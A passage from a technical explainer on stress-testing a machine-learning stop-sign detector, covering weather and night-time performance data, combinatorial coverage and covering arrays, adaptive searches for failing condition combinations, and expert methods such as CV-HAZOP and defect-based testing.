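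These models are old, but newer ones also perform worse at night. *LiDSeg* (2026) presents models trained on all four ACDC conditions, which also score lowest at night, at 54.9% to 56.0%. In *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), the general-purpose model SAM2 had a smaller drop on real images, from 82.2 in fog to 74.8 at night.

The stop-sign detector is closer to the object detectors that Mahin, Das and colleagues compared in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images to find cars, buses, trucks and people, then measured mean average precision on other clear images and on ACDC. The table gives the drop on ACDC as a share of each detector's clear-weather score.

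| Detector | Score in clear weather | Loss in fog | Loss in snow | Loss in rain | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 24% | 29% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 16% | 19% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 24% | 35% | 63% |

The table is weak evidence that fog is harmless, because the clear images come from a different dataset, so the places, cameras and traffic changed along with the weather. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues count any such gain as a loss of zero. Part of the gain came from buses, and the foggy images contain only 23 of them. For people, the detectors' scores fell by 9–13% in fog.

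The average loss at night, more than 50%, also depends on a few rare objects, because the score gives equal weight to each of the four object types. The detectors lost 73–91% of their score on trucks, but the night images contain only 22 trucks. On cars, the loss was 22–34%, which is still serious and is a much better-supported estimate than the average because the images contain 2,000 cars. The rain results also need some caution, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images, while the original ACDC release had 1,000.

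The hardest condition can depend on what the model has to find. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, a model trained separately for each condition scored 54% for traffic signs at night and at least 72% in fog, rain and snow. For people, it scored 54% in fog and 67% at night. They suggest small objects are hard to detect in fog because distant people take up few pixels and have little contrast. A stop sign 80 metres away is small too, so the stop-sign team should measure its fog curve at that distance instead of averaging over near and far signs.

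None of these experiments shows the level at which a detector starts to fail. ACDC labels all its foggy images simply as fog and doesn't give a measured visibility for each, so a team cannot plot performance against visibility or compare the images with an ODD limit of 80 metres. However, the dataset pairs each difficult image with a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint. Testing a detector on such pairs, with objects labelled in both, would remove most of the doubt about whether the weather or the scene caused a drop in performance.

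### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

On a test track, engineers can repeat the same event and change only the light. They usually test the whole car, so a failure may come from the camera, the software or the brakes.

AAA's *Full Report* (2025) describes such a test by the American Automobile Association. Cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years drove at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing their path at a right angle, by day and at night. The test used four cars, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. At night, the cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time, compared with 0% for the cars AAA tested in 2019 (AAA, 2025). This is a large improvement, though four cars are too few to represent all the cars on sale.

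Crash records also suggest that automatic braking systems for pedestrians work less well in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that these systems reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, note that this benefit did not appear on unlit roads at night, where pedestrians are at the highest risk of being killed.

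Kidd and Spivey tested three small SUVs from 2023, driving each at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a crossing. They used street lighting of 0, 10 and 20 lux and dressed the dummy in four outfits. US guidance recommends 20 lux for crossings. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials overall, but the Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, compared with 84% for the Honda and 88% for the Mazda.

The Mazda's results show how abruptly performance can change. The table gives the average reduction in the car's speed before it reached the dummy in tests with low-beam headlights. In any single trial, a reduction below 100% means the car hit the dummy.

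| Dummy's clothing | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the dummy in black, raising the light from 0 to 10 lux made almost no difference, but going from 10 to 20 lux made a very large one. Engineers who had tested only at 0 and 10 lux would have concluded that street lighting does not help this car. To find where the change happens, they would need to test several levels between 10 and 20 lux, with more repeats, since Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials for each combination of lighting, clothing and crossing direction.

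The table also shows a weakness of changing one condition at a time. With the reflective jacket, the Mazda's performance improved only slightly as the light increased. With the reflective strips, the car did not slow down, even under 20 lux, although such strips make pedestrians easier for human drivers to recognise. A team that varied the lighting only with the dummy in black would have missed this failure.

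## Choosing which combinations of conditions to test

Kidd and Spivey's results for the Mazda also show that one condition can reverse the effect of another. The reflective jacket helped at 10 lux but did harm at 20. Engineers who tested clothing at only one of these light levels would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

There are usually too many combinations of conditions to test them all, so a team needs a rule for choosing some. Any such rule depends on how many conditions must occur together to make a model fail.

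### Counting the combinations

The stop-sign table has 21 levels. A *pair* is one level from each of two dimensions, such as high fog and darkness. Fog and rain form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, fog and ambient light form 4 × 3 = 12, and the 15 ways of choosing two dimensions give 183 pairs in total. A *triple* is one level from each of three dimensions, such as high fog, darkness and a half-covered sign. There are 847 triples and 1,728 full cells.

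Each image shows one cell, which contains 15 pairs and 20 triples, so a well-chosen set of images can cover every pair without covering every cell. In the table below, each test case is one cell, which the team may photograph any number of times.

| Dimensions combined | Combinations of levels | Fewest test cases that could contain them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 183 | 16 |
| 3 | 847 | 64 |
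| 4 | 2,196 | 192 |
| 5 | 3,024 | 576 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,728 |

The last column gives lower limits, calculated from the dimensions with the most levels. Fog and rain form 16 pairs, and an image can show only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 test cases. Rain, fog and glare angle likewise form 64 triples, so covering all triples takes at least 64. A real design may need a few more cases than the lower limit, though one with exactly 64 exists for the triples.

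The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are divided into more levels. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obscuration. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data, but they ask the team to show where the gaps are and explain why those gaps do not undermine the safety case.

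Paterson and colleagues set the stop-sign detector a more demanding target of obtaining samples of each viable combination in the table, but they write that complete coverage is unlikely to be possible for most real systems. Even if a team collected one image per cell, a single correct answer would be little evidence of how well the detector performs in that cell. At 20 images per cell, the team would need 34,560 images, many showing conditions that a car might not meet in years of driving.

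### Covering every pair with a few test cases

Software testers faced this problem long before machine learning. Their usual solution is to pick a number *t* and make sure that the tests include every combination of levels of any *t* dimensions. The *t-way coverage* of a dataset is

(number of different *t*-way combinations in the data) ÷ (number of *t*-way combinations that can occur).

A *covering array* is a list of test cases with a *t*-way coverage of 100%.

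A small set of tests that covers every pair is easy to build by hand. The three stop-sign dimensions that have three levels each (ambient light, obscuration and damage) form 27 cells and 27 pairs. To build the set, a tester draws a grid with a row for each level of light and a column for each level of obscuration, then writes a level of damage in each square so that no level appears twice in any row or column.

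| | Sign uncovered | 10% covered | 50% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal light** | no damage | minor | severe |
| **Bright** | minor | severe | no damage |
| **Dark** | severe | no damage | minor |

Each square is one test case, and the grid has one square for each of the nine pairs of light and obscuration. Every row contains all three levels of damage, so the test cases also include all nine pairs of light and damage. Every column does too, so they include all nine pairs of obscuration and damage. The nine test cases therefore contain all 27 pairs. If the team failed to photograph one test case, three pairs would be missing and the 2-way coverage would fall to 24 out of 27, or 89%.

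The grid covers only 9 of the 27 three-way combinations. One of the 18 missing combinations is a severely damaged, half-covered sign in the dark, probably the hardest of all. The team can include it by swapping "minor" and "severe" throughout the grid, which leaves all the pairs covered. All levels are interchangeable in a covering array, so a team that wants particular hard combinations has to place them first and build the rest of the array around them. The combinations that experts name are good candidates to place first.

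People normally use a program to choose test cases for all six dimensions. A common approach is to add one case at a time, choosing whichever contains the most pairs still missing.

A covering array is much more reliable than a random sample for including rare pairs. At the illustrative rates used earlier, fog and a half-hidden sign occur together in 8 of 10,000 images, so a random set of 1,000 images has a 45% chance of containing none. An array of about 16 test cases always includes the pair. However, 16 cases can contain at most 320 of the 847 triples. They can include at most 16 of the 36 combinations of fog, light and obscuration, so the array may well omit the combination of high fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign.

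### Designing around impossible combinations

Ruling out sun glare at night removes 3 of the 183 pairs and 42 of the 847 triples, as well as the 432 cells already crossed out. If a team leaves those three pairs in its count, its 2-way coverage can't exceed about 98%.

The team also has to change the design so that the program applies the rule while it builds the array. Deleting the impossible cases from an ordinary array could leave other pairs untested, because each deleted case contains 14 other pairs, and some of those may appear nowhere else.

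Ruling out combinations can increase the number of test cases. Darkness must appear with all four levels of fog, which takes at least four cases, none of which can include glare. Pairing "no glare" with normal light and with bright light takes at least two more. Each of the three glare angles must also appear with all four levels of fog, which takes 12. The total is at least 18, compared with 16 before. By the same reasoning, the minimum for triples rises from 64 to 72.

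If glare can also come from headlights, a program that follows this rule will leave out every image of glare at night, and the coverage report will still show 100%.

### How many conditions a software fault needs

Testing pairs or triples of conditions makes sense if few failures depend on more than two or three conditions, and there is good evidence that this is true of ordinary software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied the question between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. One of its examples is a fault that appears only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2. Testing every altitude with one volume may miss the fault, but testing every pair of altitude and volume levels will reveal it,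 provided that the levels separate volumes below 2.2 from the rest.

The share of failures caused by single values, pairs and larger combinations varies between programs, and between parts of the same program. For a web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures. Pairs caused another 30%, and three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90% in total. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a study of software that plans spacecraft operations. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of two classes of planning bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

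NIST (2016) adds that neither its own researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six parameters. It therefore regards testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason. Kuhn was more careful in an earlier summary of six studies, where the maximum number of parameters involved in a failure was between four and six. He called the data "certainly not conclusive" and noted that the researchers in one study had planted the errors themselves. Such counts are also limited because testers are unlikely to have discovered a failure that needs eight unusual conditions.

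For the stop-sign detector, the low end of the advice, covering all 4-way combinations, takes at least 192 test cases. The high end, covering all 6-way combinations, takes far more work because it requires testing every combination in the table.

### Whether the same holds for learned models

The pattern in ordinary software plausibly arises because programmers write conditions such as "if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2", and a single condition rarely mentions many variables. A neural network has no such conditions. Fog, darkness and a branch in front of the sign all change the same pixels, and each of those pixels can affect the answer, so nothing in the network's structure limits a failure to two or three causes.

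A learned model also rarely fails on every image of a combination. The faulty program above fails whenever the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2, so one test of that combination is enough to catch it. A detector, however, might miss 10% of the signs in foggy, dark images. One such image would then reveal the problem 10% of the time, while 30 images of different signs would reveal it 96% of the time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) also says that testing each combination once may be inadequate.

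Cody and colleagues tried combinatorial coverage on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. To describe each image, they used four features:

- which digit it was;
- whether the digit contained a closed loop;
- how much ink it had, in four bands;
- its position on a map that a second network had produced by compressing the images, divided into 25 regions.

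Each image therefore contained six pairs of levels. The researchers called an image "not covered" if at least one of its six pairs never occurred in the upright digits. They compared the network's accuracy on covered and uncovered images at each angle.

| Rotation | Uncovered images, out of about 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
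| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with an unfamiliar pair. The exact pair mattered as well as the general region of the map. When the researchers also counted all the other images from the regions where those images fell, the gap at 30 degrees shrank from 25 points to 11. Before running the model, a team could use the stricter method, which counts only images with an unfamiliar pair, to pick test images that are likely to be hard.

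The result depends heavily on the choice of features. In early experiments without the map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the loops or the amount of ink. The other features described the images correctly but had little to do with what made them hard. A stop-sign table missing the feature that matters could have the same problem, even if the team covered all its pairs.

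Cody and colleagues also report that coverage can help choose training sets that make a model more robust. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier failure analysis in which training data with greater coverage produced a better model. These results support using pairs to choose data. But the MNIST study used only pairs, so it cannot show whether failures of learned models tend to involve two conditions or five.

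*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests more directly whether a model's scores under one or two changes to an image predict its scores under three or four. If they do, a team can spend most of its testing effort on pairs of changes.

They used five tasks. Two were classifying German traffic signs and detecting objects in street scenes, and the other three involved handwritten digits, small photographs and pairs of written questions. For each task they combined three kinds of change. With the traffic signs, for example, they darkened the images, added video transmission errors and blurred them. Each change had five levels of severity plus "none", which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have one change, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

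They ran the model on the first 91 of these and used the results to train a *random forest*, a separate statistical model that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The random forest then predicted the scores for the 125 combinations with three changes. The researchers also ran the model on those 125, so they could check the predictions.

They report an error below 7% for averages over groups of combinations, including in tests with four kinds of change. Over 90% of the individual predicted scores were within 10 percentage points of the true scores, although that figure includes the 91 combinations used to train the random forest. They also compared their method with picking the same number of combinations at random. Starting with single changes and pairs gave better predictions from less data, and for most tasks 20–30% of the combinations were enough.

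This is the best evidence that pairs of conditions carry most of the information about a learned model, but it is weaker for the combinations that matter most in a stress set. In the group where all three changes had a severity of at least 3 out of 5, the error in the predicted average score reached 10.9 points. With an error of that size, a team could predict a score of 0.91 for a detector that actually scores 0.80, and wrongly conclude that it meets a requirement of 0.90. Arif and colleagues note that the effects become harder to predict as the changes become more numerous and more severe, and that their method can misjudge a model that fails only when three conditions occur together.

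All the changes were also artificial. Several strong changes combined can make an image unrecognisable even to a person, and testers then can't learn anything about safety from a wrong answer. Arif and colleagues measured how much the altered images differed from normal ones. The measure helped, but some images with equal values were recognisable and others were not, so somebody still has to look at them.

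For the stop-sign detector, the same approach would start with a clean, uncovered sign in dry, normal light. Changing one condition at a time adds 15 tests, and changing two at a time adds 93. With the starting point, that makes 109 of the 1,728 possible combinations, each tested with enough images to yield a score. Adding all 305 tests that change three conditions would nearly quadruple the work. On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to run the 109 tests and then a selection of the 305, but not to call the 109 "effectively exhaustive".

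### When two conditions cost more than their sum

A team can tell whether two conditions interact by comparing their joint effect with their separate effects. In an example from Arif and colleagues, with invented numbers, a model is right on 90% of images under one condition and 80% under another. If the conditions act independently, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of images with both. Subtracting the two losses, 10 and 20 points, from 100% gives 70%. A score clearly below 70% means that each condition makes the other's effect worse.

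Multiplying the scores assumes that the model is almost always right on unaltered images. The street-scene detector in the *TestifAI* experiments was right on only 82% of them. Multiplying two of its scores would count its failures on unaltered images twice, so testers should divide the product by 0.82.

The joint loss from two conditions can be much larger than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose a detector needs the contrast between a sign and its background to be at least 0.2. On a clear day the contrast is 0.6. Fog or darkness alone halves it to 0.3, and the detector still finds the sign. Together they reduce it to 0.15, and the detector misses the sign. Testing the two conditions separately would not reveal this failure.

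Measured examples are harder to find than this reasoning suggests. Arif and colleagues mention only the possibility that a lane detector copes with fog or motion blur alone but fails when both are present. The ACDC images can't be used to test for this kind of failure in combined fog and darkness, because each recording has only one difficult condition.

The MNIST results come close to measuring a case where two conditions together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Accuracy on covered images at 15 degrees was 96%. It was 15 points lower for images with an unfamiliar pair at the same angle, and 20 points lower for covered images at 30 degrees. If these losses simply added, accuracy on uncovered images at 30 degrees would be 61%, but it was only 51%. At 45 degrees, the same calculation gives 34%, but accuracy was 18%. The effect had disappeared by 90 degrees because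 accuracy was already near the 10% that guessing would achieve.

This comparison is imperfect because an unfamiliar pair of features is not an operating condition like fog, and because the uncovered images at different angles contain different digits and different unfamiliar pairs. It is still evidence that two difficulties together can reduce a network's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

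The Mazda's results are better evidence that real conditions interact, though in another way. With the dummy in plain black at 20 lux, the car cut its speed by 84%. Adding the jacket alone lowered that reduction by 22 percentage points, and dimming the light to 10 lux alone lowered it by 53. If these effects simply added up, both changes together would leave a reduction of 9%. The actual reduction was 58%, because the jacket increased it at 10 lux. With so few trials, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

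A team building a stop-sign detector could test it on the same signs, at the same distances, in four conditions: clear daylight, fog by day, a clear night and a foggy night. If the detector does much worse on the foggy night than the other three scores predict, the team has a reason to test more combinations that include both fog and darkness.

### Weighting and projecting the dimensions

An ordinary covering array doesn't suit a learned model, because it only has to include each pair of conditions once and it treats all pairs as equally important. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point to *quantitative projection coverage* as a way to deal with the very large number of combinations.

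Projecting a dataset onto two dimensions means grouping the data by those two and ignoring the others. For example, projecting the stop-sign data onto fog and ambient light gives 4 × 3 = 12 groups, regardless of rain or the state of the sign. Checking every projection onto two dimensions is the same as checking 2-way coverage. The quantitative version of this check sets a minimum number of images for each group, which can be larger where a failure would matter more.

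For example, the team might want at least 5 images of every pair but 30 of high fog in the dark. With 30 varied images, it has a good chance of noticing that the detector misses one foggy sign in ten at night. A single image of the pair, as in a fixed array, would probably not reveal this. The extra images can also have different levels of rain, obscuration and damage, so they add new triples without requiring more images.

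How serious a failure is can depend on the combination of conditions as well as on each condition. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that failing to recognise pedestrians may be most critical on a city street by day, and failing to recognise vehicles on a highway at night. They propose specifying a required performance for each combination of time and weather instead of one figure for all. The stop-sign requirement is 0.90 for every combination in the table, but a team could reasonably require more where the car drives fastest.

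A team can also test some dimensions more deeply than others. If it suspects that fog, darkness and obscuration interact, it can require all 36 combinations of those three and only pairs for everything else. That takes at least 36 test cases, compared with 64 for all triples.

Projection can miss failures because each group contains many full cells. High fog in the dark contains 144 if glare at night is possible, so 30 images cover at most about a fifth of them. If the detector fails only when the sign is also half covered and badly damaged, the 30 images may not include that combination. The weights also depend on a judgement about where failures matter or are likely, so conditions where nobody expected a failure get the fewest images. Because the weights follow importance rather than frequency, the data also do not represent ordinary driving.

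### Searching for combinations that fail

A covering array is fixed before the first test, so an early failure does not change which cases come next. An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. For the stop-sign detector, it could work like this:

1. Score the detector under each condition alone and under each pair.
2. Pick the pairs with the lowest scores, and those that score much lower than their separate effects predict.
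3. Add one further condition to each of them, and score the new triples.
4. Continue from the worst triples, and stop when the budget runs out or the scores no longer fall.
5. Around each failure, remove one condition at a time to find out which ones it needs.

If high fog in the dark is the worst pair, a third condition can be added in only seven ways: three levels of rain, two of obscuration and two of damage, with sun glare ruled out. The team can therefore explore the triples that contain any of ten bad pairs with roughly 100 tests, about a third of the number needed for all triples. It can then test combinations of four or five conditions, which an array of pairs or triples covers only by chance. It can also try values between the levels, such as a visibility of 110 metres, where an array would use one value for the whole band.

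The last step in the list helps the developers decide which images to collect. A detector may fail on an image with heavy rain, fog, darkness and a bent sign because of all four conditions or only two of them. If it still fails without the rain and the bend, the team knows to collect images that combine fog and darkness.

Searches of this kind need images on demand, so testers usually alter images or use simulators. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical task for whole driving systems as generating critical scenarios that lead to failures, such as collisions. Most of the work in the surveys it covers uses simulators, because tests on real roads are expensive.

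Other methods generate the images with a neural network. Hawkins and colleagues mention DeepRoad, which produces varied driving scenes to find inconsistent behaviour. It uses a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks in which one learns to make images that the other cannot tell from real ones. Arif and colleagues describe CIT4DNN, which learns a compressed description of the images, then uses combinatorial testing on the dimensions of that description to generate rare inputs.

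Unlike an array or a weighted projection of the listed dimensions, such methods can reach images that no one thought to list. But Arif and colleagues point out that CIT4DNN does not guarantee that its inputs correspond to any meaningful change. If a failure lies at an unusual point on an unnamed axis, the team cannot tell whether the failure is inside the ODD or which photographs would confirm it.

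The steps above are efficient because they follow the worst pairs, but this also means they will not find a triple that fails although all three of its pairs look fine. If the contrast example had one more condition, a detector might tolerate any two losses of contrast but not three. Arif and colleagues found that a modest number of tests with three changes improved their predictions for four, and they recommend reserving some tests for triples when a team suspects such failures. It makes sense to choose these tests from a covering array of triples, which spreads them over the whole table instead of concentrating them around known failures.

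## Consulting experts to find hard cases

Covering arrays and adaptive searches both start from the conditions in the table, so neither will add a condition that was left out. Experts can name missing conditions and say which of the 1,728 combinations in the table a detector is most likely to get wrong.

### Who the experts are

Few people both have seen the task go wrong many times and know how the equipment behaves, so for the stop-sign detector, a team could consult the people below. The cases in the last column are illustrative.

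| Expert | What they know | A case they might name |
|---|---|---|
| Driving instructors, lorry drivers | Where people overlook signs | A sign just past a bend, behind a summer hedge |
| Road maintenance crews | How signs age | A sign whose red has faded to pink |
| Camera engineers | How a lens and sensor turn light into pixels | Low sun on a dirty windscreen |
| Meteorologists | Which conditions occur together | Freezing fog that also coats the sign in ice |
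| Safety analysts | Which errors lead to harm | A false detection with a lorry close behind |
| People who ran earlier systems | Which failures have already happened | A stop sign printed on an advertisement |

For a component that reads medical scans, the experts to consult would be clinicians instead of drivers. A radiologist knows which diseases look alike on a scan, and a radiographer knows how a patient's movement blurs the image.

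The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT, 2014) expects flaws that affected earlier systems to cause problems for new ones under comparable conditions. Old failures are therefore good candidates for the test set, but the team still has to check that they apply to the new equipment. A camera with better exposure control, for example, may not share its predecessor's trouble with low sun.

### Why drivers and detectors find different signs hard

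Paterson and colleagues recommend two sources of hard cases, human drivers and earlier autonomous systems, which would produce partly different lists. Their example of a sign obscured by a branch in fog and low light probably belongs on both lists, because all three conditions reduce the information that reaches an eye or a camera.

Some cases are hard for human drivers but easy for a detector because the difficulty comes from the driver. A tired driver may miss a clean stop sign in full daylight, but a photograph of that sign is an easy test for a detector, which processes every frame in the same way. Many crash records for human drivers involve lapses of attention, so a team that copied its hard cases from them would include easy images in its stress set.

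A flickering street lamp has the opposite effect. If it flickers 50 times a second, a driver sees steady light. A camera whose exposure is much shorter than one flicker may catch the lamp at its dimmest, so a sign that looks well lit to the driver comes out dark in some frames. A similar mismatch was measured with the reflective strips, which help drivers but did not make the Mazda slow down.

Drivers can also guess from the surroundings that a sign is there. Most will slow down if they see a white line across the road and a pole behind a bush, but the detector has to find the sign itself. Asking drivers which signs they *missed* may therefore produce a shorter list than asking which signs they could not see properly.

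### Guide-word analysis

Both lists depend on what people happen to remember. In *hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, people instead consider every part of a system in turn. To analyse a cooling pipe, engineers combine a parameter such as flow with short guide words to get "no flow", "less flow" and "reverse flow". They then ask what each would mean in their plant and what harm could follow.

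Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted the method to computer vision, the field that develops software for interpreting images. They built their catalogue as follows:

1. **Model the system.** Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Anything that loses information on the way counts as a hazard.
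2. **Divide the model into locations.** They used seven: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
3. **List the parameters of each location.** The medium has five: transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.
4. **Combine every parameter with every guide word.** Seven of the 17 guide words are standard, such as "no", "more" and "part of". The researchers added ten for space and time, such as "close or remote" and "faster or slower".
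5. **Interpret each combination.** The analysts write down what it could mean, what would follow and how that could harm the result.

These are some of the entries, in simplified form:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Medium, particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Blurred particles hide the scene |
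| Object, reflectance | As well as | The object has shiny and dull areas | Glare distorts recognition |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the outline of its opening | The algorithm takes the outline for an object |
| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Lost detail in dark areas |

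The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some had several meanings and others had none, and the analysts ended up with 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine computer vision experts a year. By 2019 the catalogue had grown to 1,469 entries, according to Kuwajima and colleagues, who suggested that a test set could aim to include them all. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, gives the number as 1,470.

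A team with a specific task can start from the existing catalogue instead of repeating that year of work. It can drop the entries that don't apply and rewrite the rest for its own system. It should also expect to add entries, because the catalogue covers computer vision in general and contains little about how road signs age.

### From a guide word to a data request

The transparency of the air is one condition that matters for the stop-sign detector. One of Zendel's entries combines it with the guide word "less" to describe fog or haze, which makes objects harder to see the farther away they are. The other three rows below are new examples made with the same guide words.

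| Guide word | Meaning for the detector | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Smoke hides everything | Outside the ODD, so test the fallback instead |
| Less | Even fog, thicker than usual | Already in the table; check for images near the 80-metre limit |
| Spatial aperiodic (irregular in space) | Fog in patches | Missing from the table; request images |
| Temporal aperiodic (irregular in time) | Spray from a lorry hides the sign for a few frames | Missing from the table; request video |

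Patchy fog matters because it can make a correct measurement misleading. Suppose the car is 80 metres from a sign. Over the first 40 metres the visibility is 800 metres, and over the last 40 it is 80 metres. By the formula for uniform fog, applied to each half, the share of light that arrives directly is

0.05^(40/800) × 0.05^(40/80) = 0.05^0.55 = 19%.

An instrument on the car measures a visibility of 800 metres, which puts the image in the "low" fog level. Even fog with that visibility would let 74% of the light through, but only 19% arrives. That matches even fog with a visibility of about 145 metres, which is in the "high" level. If the detector fails on this image, the team will count the failure under "low" fog and may look for the wrong cause.

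The team can now write a request that somebody who was not at the meeting could follow:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Condition | By day, without rain: visibility of 80–100 m around the sign and at least 500 m at the car |
| Origin | Medium, transparency, "spatial aperiodic" |
| Why it may be hard | The fog hides the sign, but the reading at the car suggests a clear view |
| Inside the ODD? | Yes, visibility is at least 80 m everywhere |
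| Amount | 30 different signs, each filmed from 80 m away until the car stops |
| To record | Visibility at the car and at the sign, and the distance in each frame |
| Correct result | The detector finds each sign in at least 95% of its frames |
| Proposed by | Meteorologist, checked by a camera engineer |

Collectors asked for "more images of patchy fog" would have to decide how thick the fog should be and where to measure it, and they would probably choose whatever was easiest to film.

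### Working back from the accident

A guide-word analysis starts with a change in the conditions and works forward to its effects. Engineers can also start with an accident and work back to its causes. For example, a car may drive through a stop sign because low sun behind the sign turned it into a dark outline. The low sun is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour even though every part is working as designed. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers such hazards.

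For the stop-sign detector, a search for triggering conditions could go like this:

1. Name the hazardous behaviour, such as driving into a junction without stopping.
2. Work out which error would cause it. One missed frame would not, but missing the sign in every frame until it is too late to brake would.
3. List what the detector probably relies on, such as the red colour, the eight-sided outline and the contrast with the background.
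4. For each of these, look for conditions in the ODD that would remove it. Yellow street lighting can make red look brown, and snow on the top edge changes the outline.
5. Ask whether another part of the car would prevent the accident. If a map shows the junction, for example, the car may stop anyway.
6. Write a data request for each condition that could still cause harm.

The third step is partly guesswork, because nobody programmed the detector to look for red or eight sides. The team can check a guess on development data, for instance by changing the colour of some signs and seeing whether the score falls.

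The same steps also work for false detections, which the stop-sign table neglects, since all six of its features make a real sign harder to see. A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind, and Paterson and colleagues mention that a detector could mistake a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign. A safety analyst who starts from the rear-end collision is much more likely to think of photographing an advertising board, which no combination in the table would lead anyone to do.

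Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, observe that ISO 21448 requires test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting it, and they propose their own process.

### Starting from known kinds of defect

Sahu and Carlan borrow their idea from software testing. Programmers know that dividing by zero can crash a program, so testers look for inputs that would make this happen. This is *defect-based testing*, in which a good test is likely to reveal a particular kind of defect at a reasonable cost.

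For machine learning, the kinds of defect include missed objects, false detections and gaps in the data. Sahu and Carlan's process has four steps:

1. Choose a way to measure or alter the test data, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply it, and collect more data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Run the model on the new data. If its score drops, the new data have exposed a weakness.
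4. Repeat with another measure to look for other kinds of defect.

They tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and on a model that marks railway tracks in images. To save effort, they altered existing images instead of collecting new ones.

| Model | Change to the images | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign recogniser | Artificial snow | 3.33% of signs missed | 32.6% missed |
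| Stop-sign recogniser | Artificial images that produce new patterns of activity in the network | 3.33% missed | 98.33% missed |
| Track finder | Artificial fog | Overlap score of 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Track finder | Random pixel noise | 57.89% | Under 5% |

The snow result is useful to a safety team because real cars drive in snow, and the recogniser went from missing one sign in 30 to missing about one in three. The result for new patterns of activity is harder to use, because even a blank image would lower the score. Before adding an image to a stress set, somebody has to judge whether it could occur inside the ODD and whether the sign in it is still recognisable.

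One of Sahu and Carlan's measures can suggest new combinations of conditions, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They want to filter the suggestions by how likely they are in real life and how difficult they are to obtain. A meteorologist could quickly judge how likely the rainbow combination is. Sahu and Carlan also say that developers should check whether images altered to fool a model could occur in the ODD.

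The railway example shows what can happen when the list of conditions is incomplete. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a 2-way coverage of 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. The list left out fog, which any train driver could have named, so the lack of foggy images did not lower the coverage, although artificial fog reduced the model's score by nearly 14 points.

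### How well expert lists work

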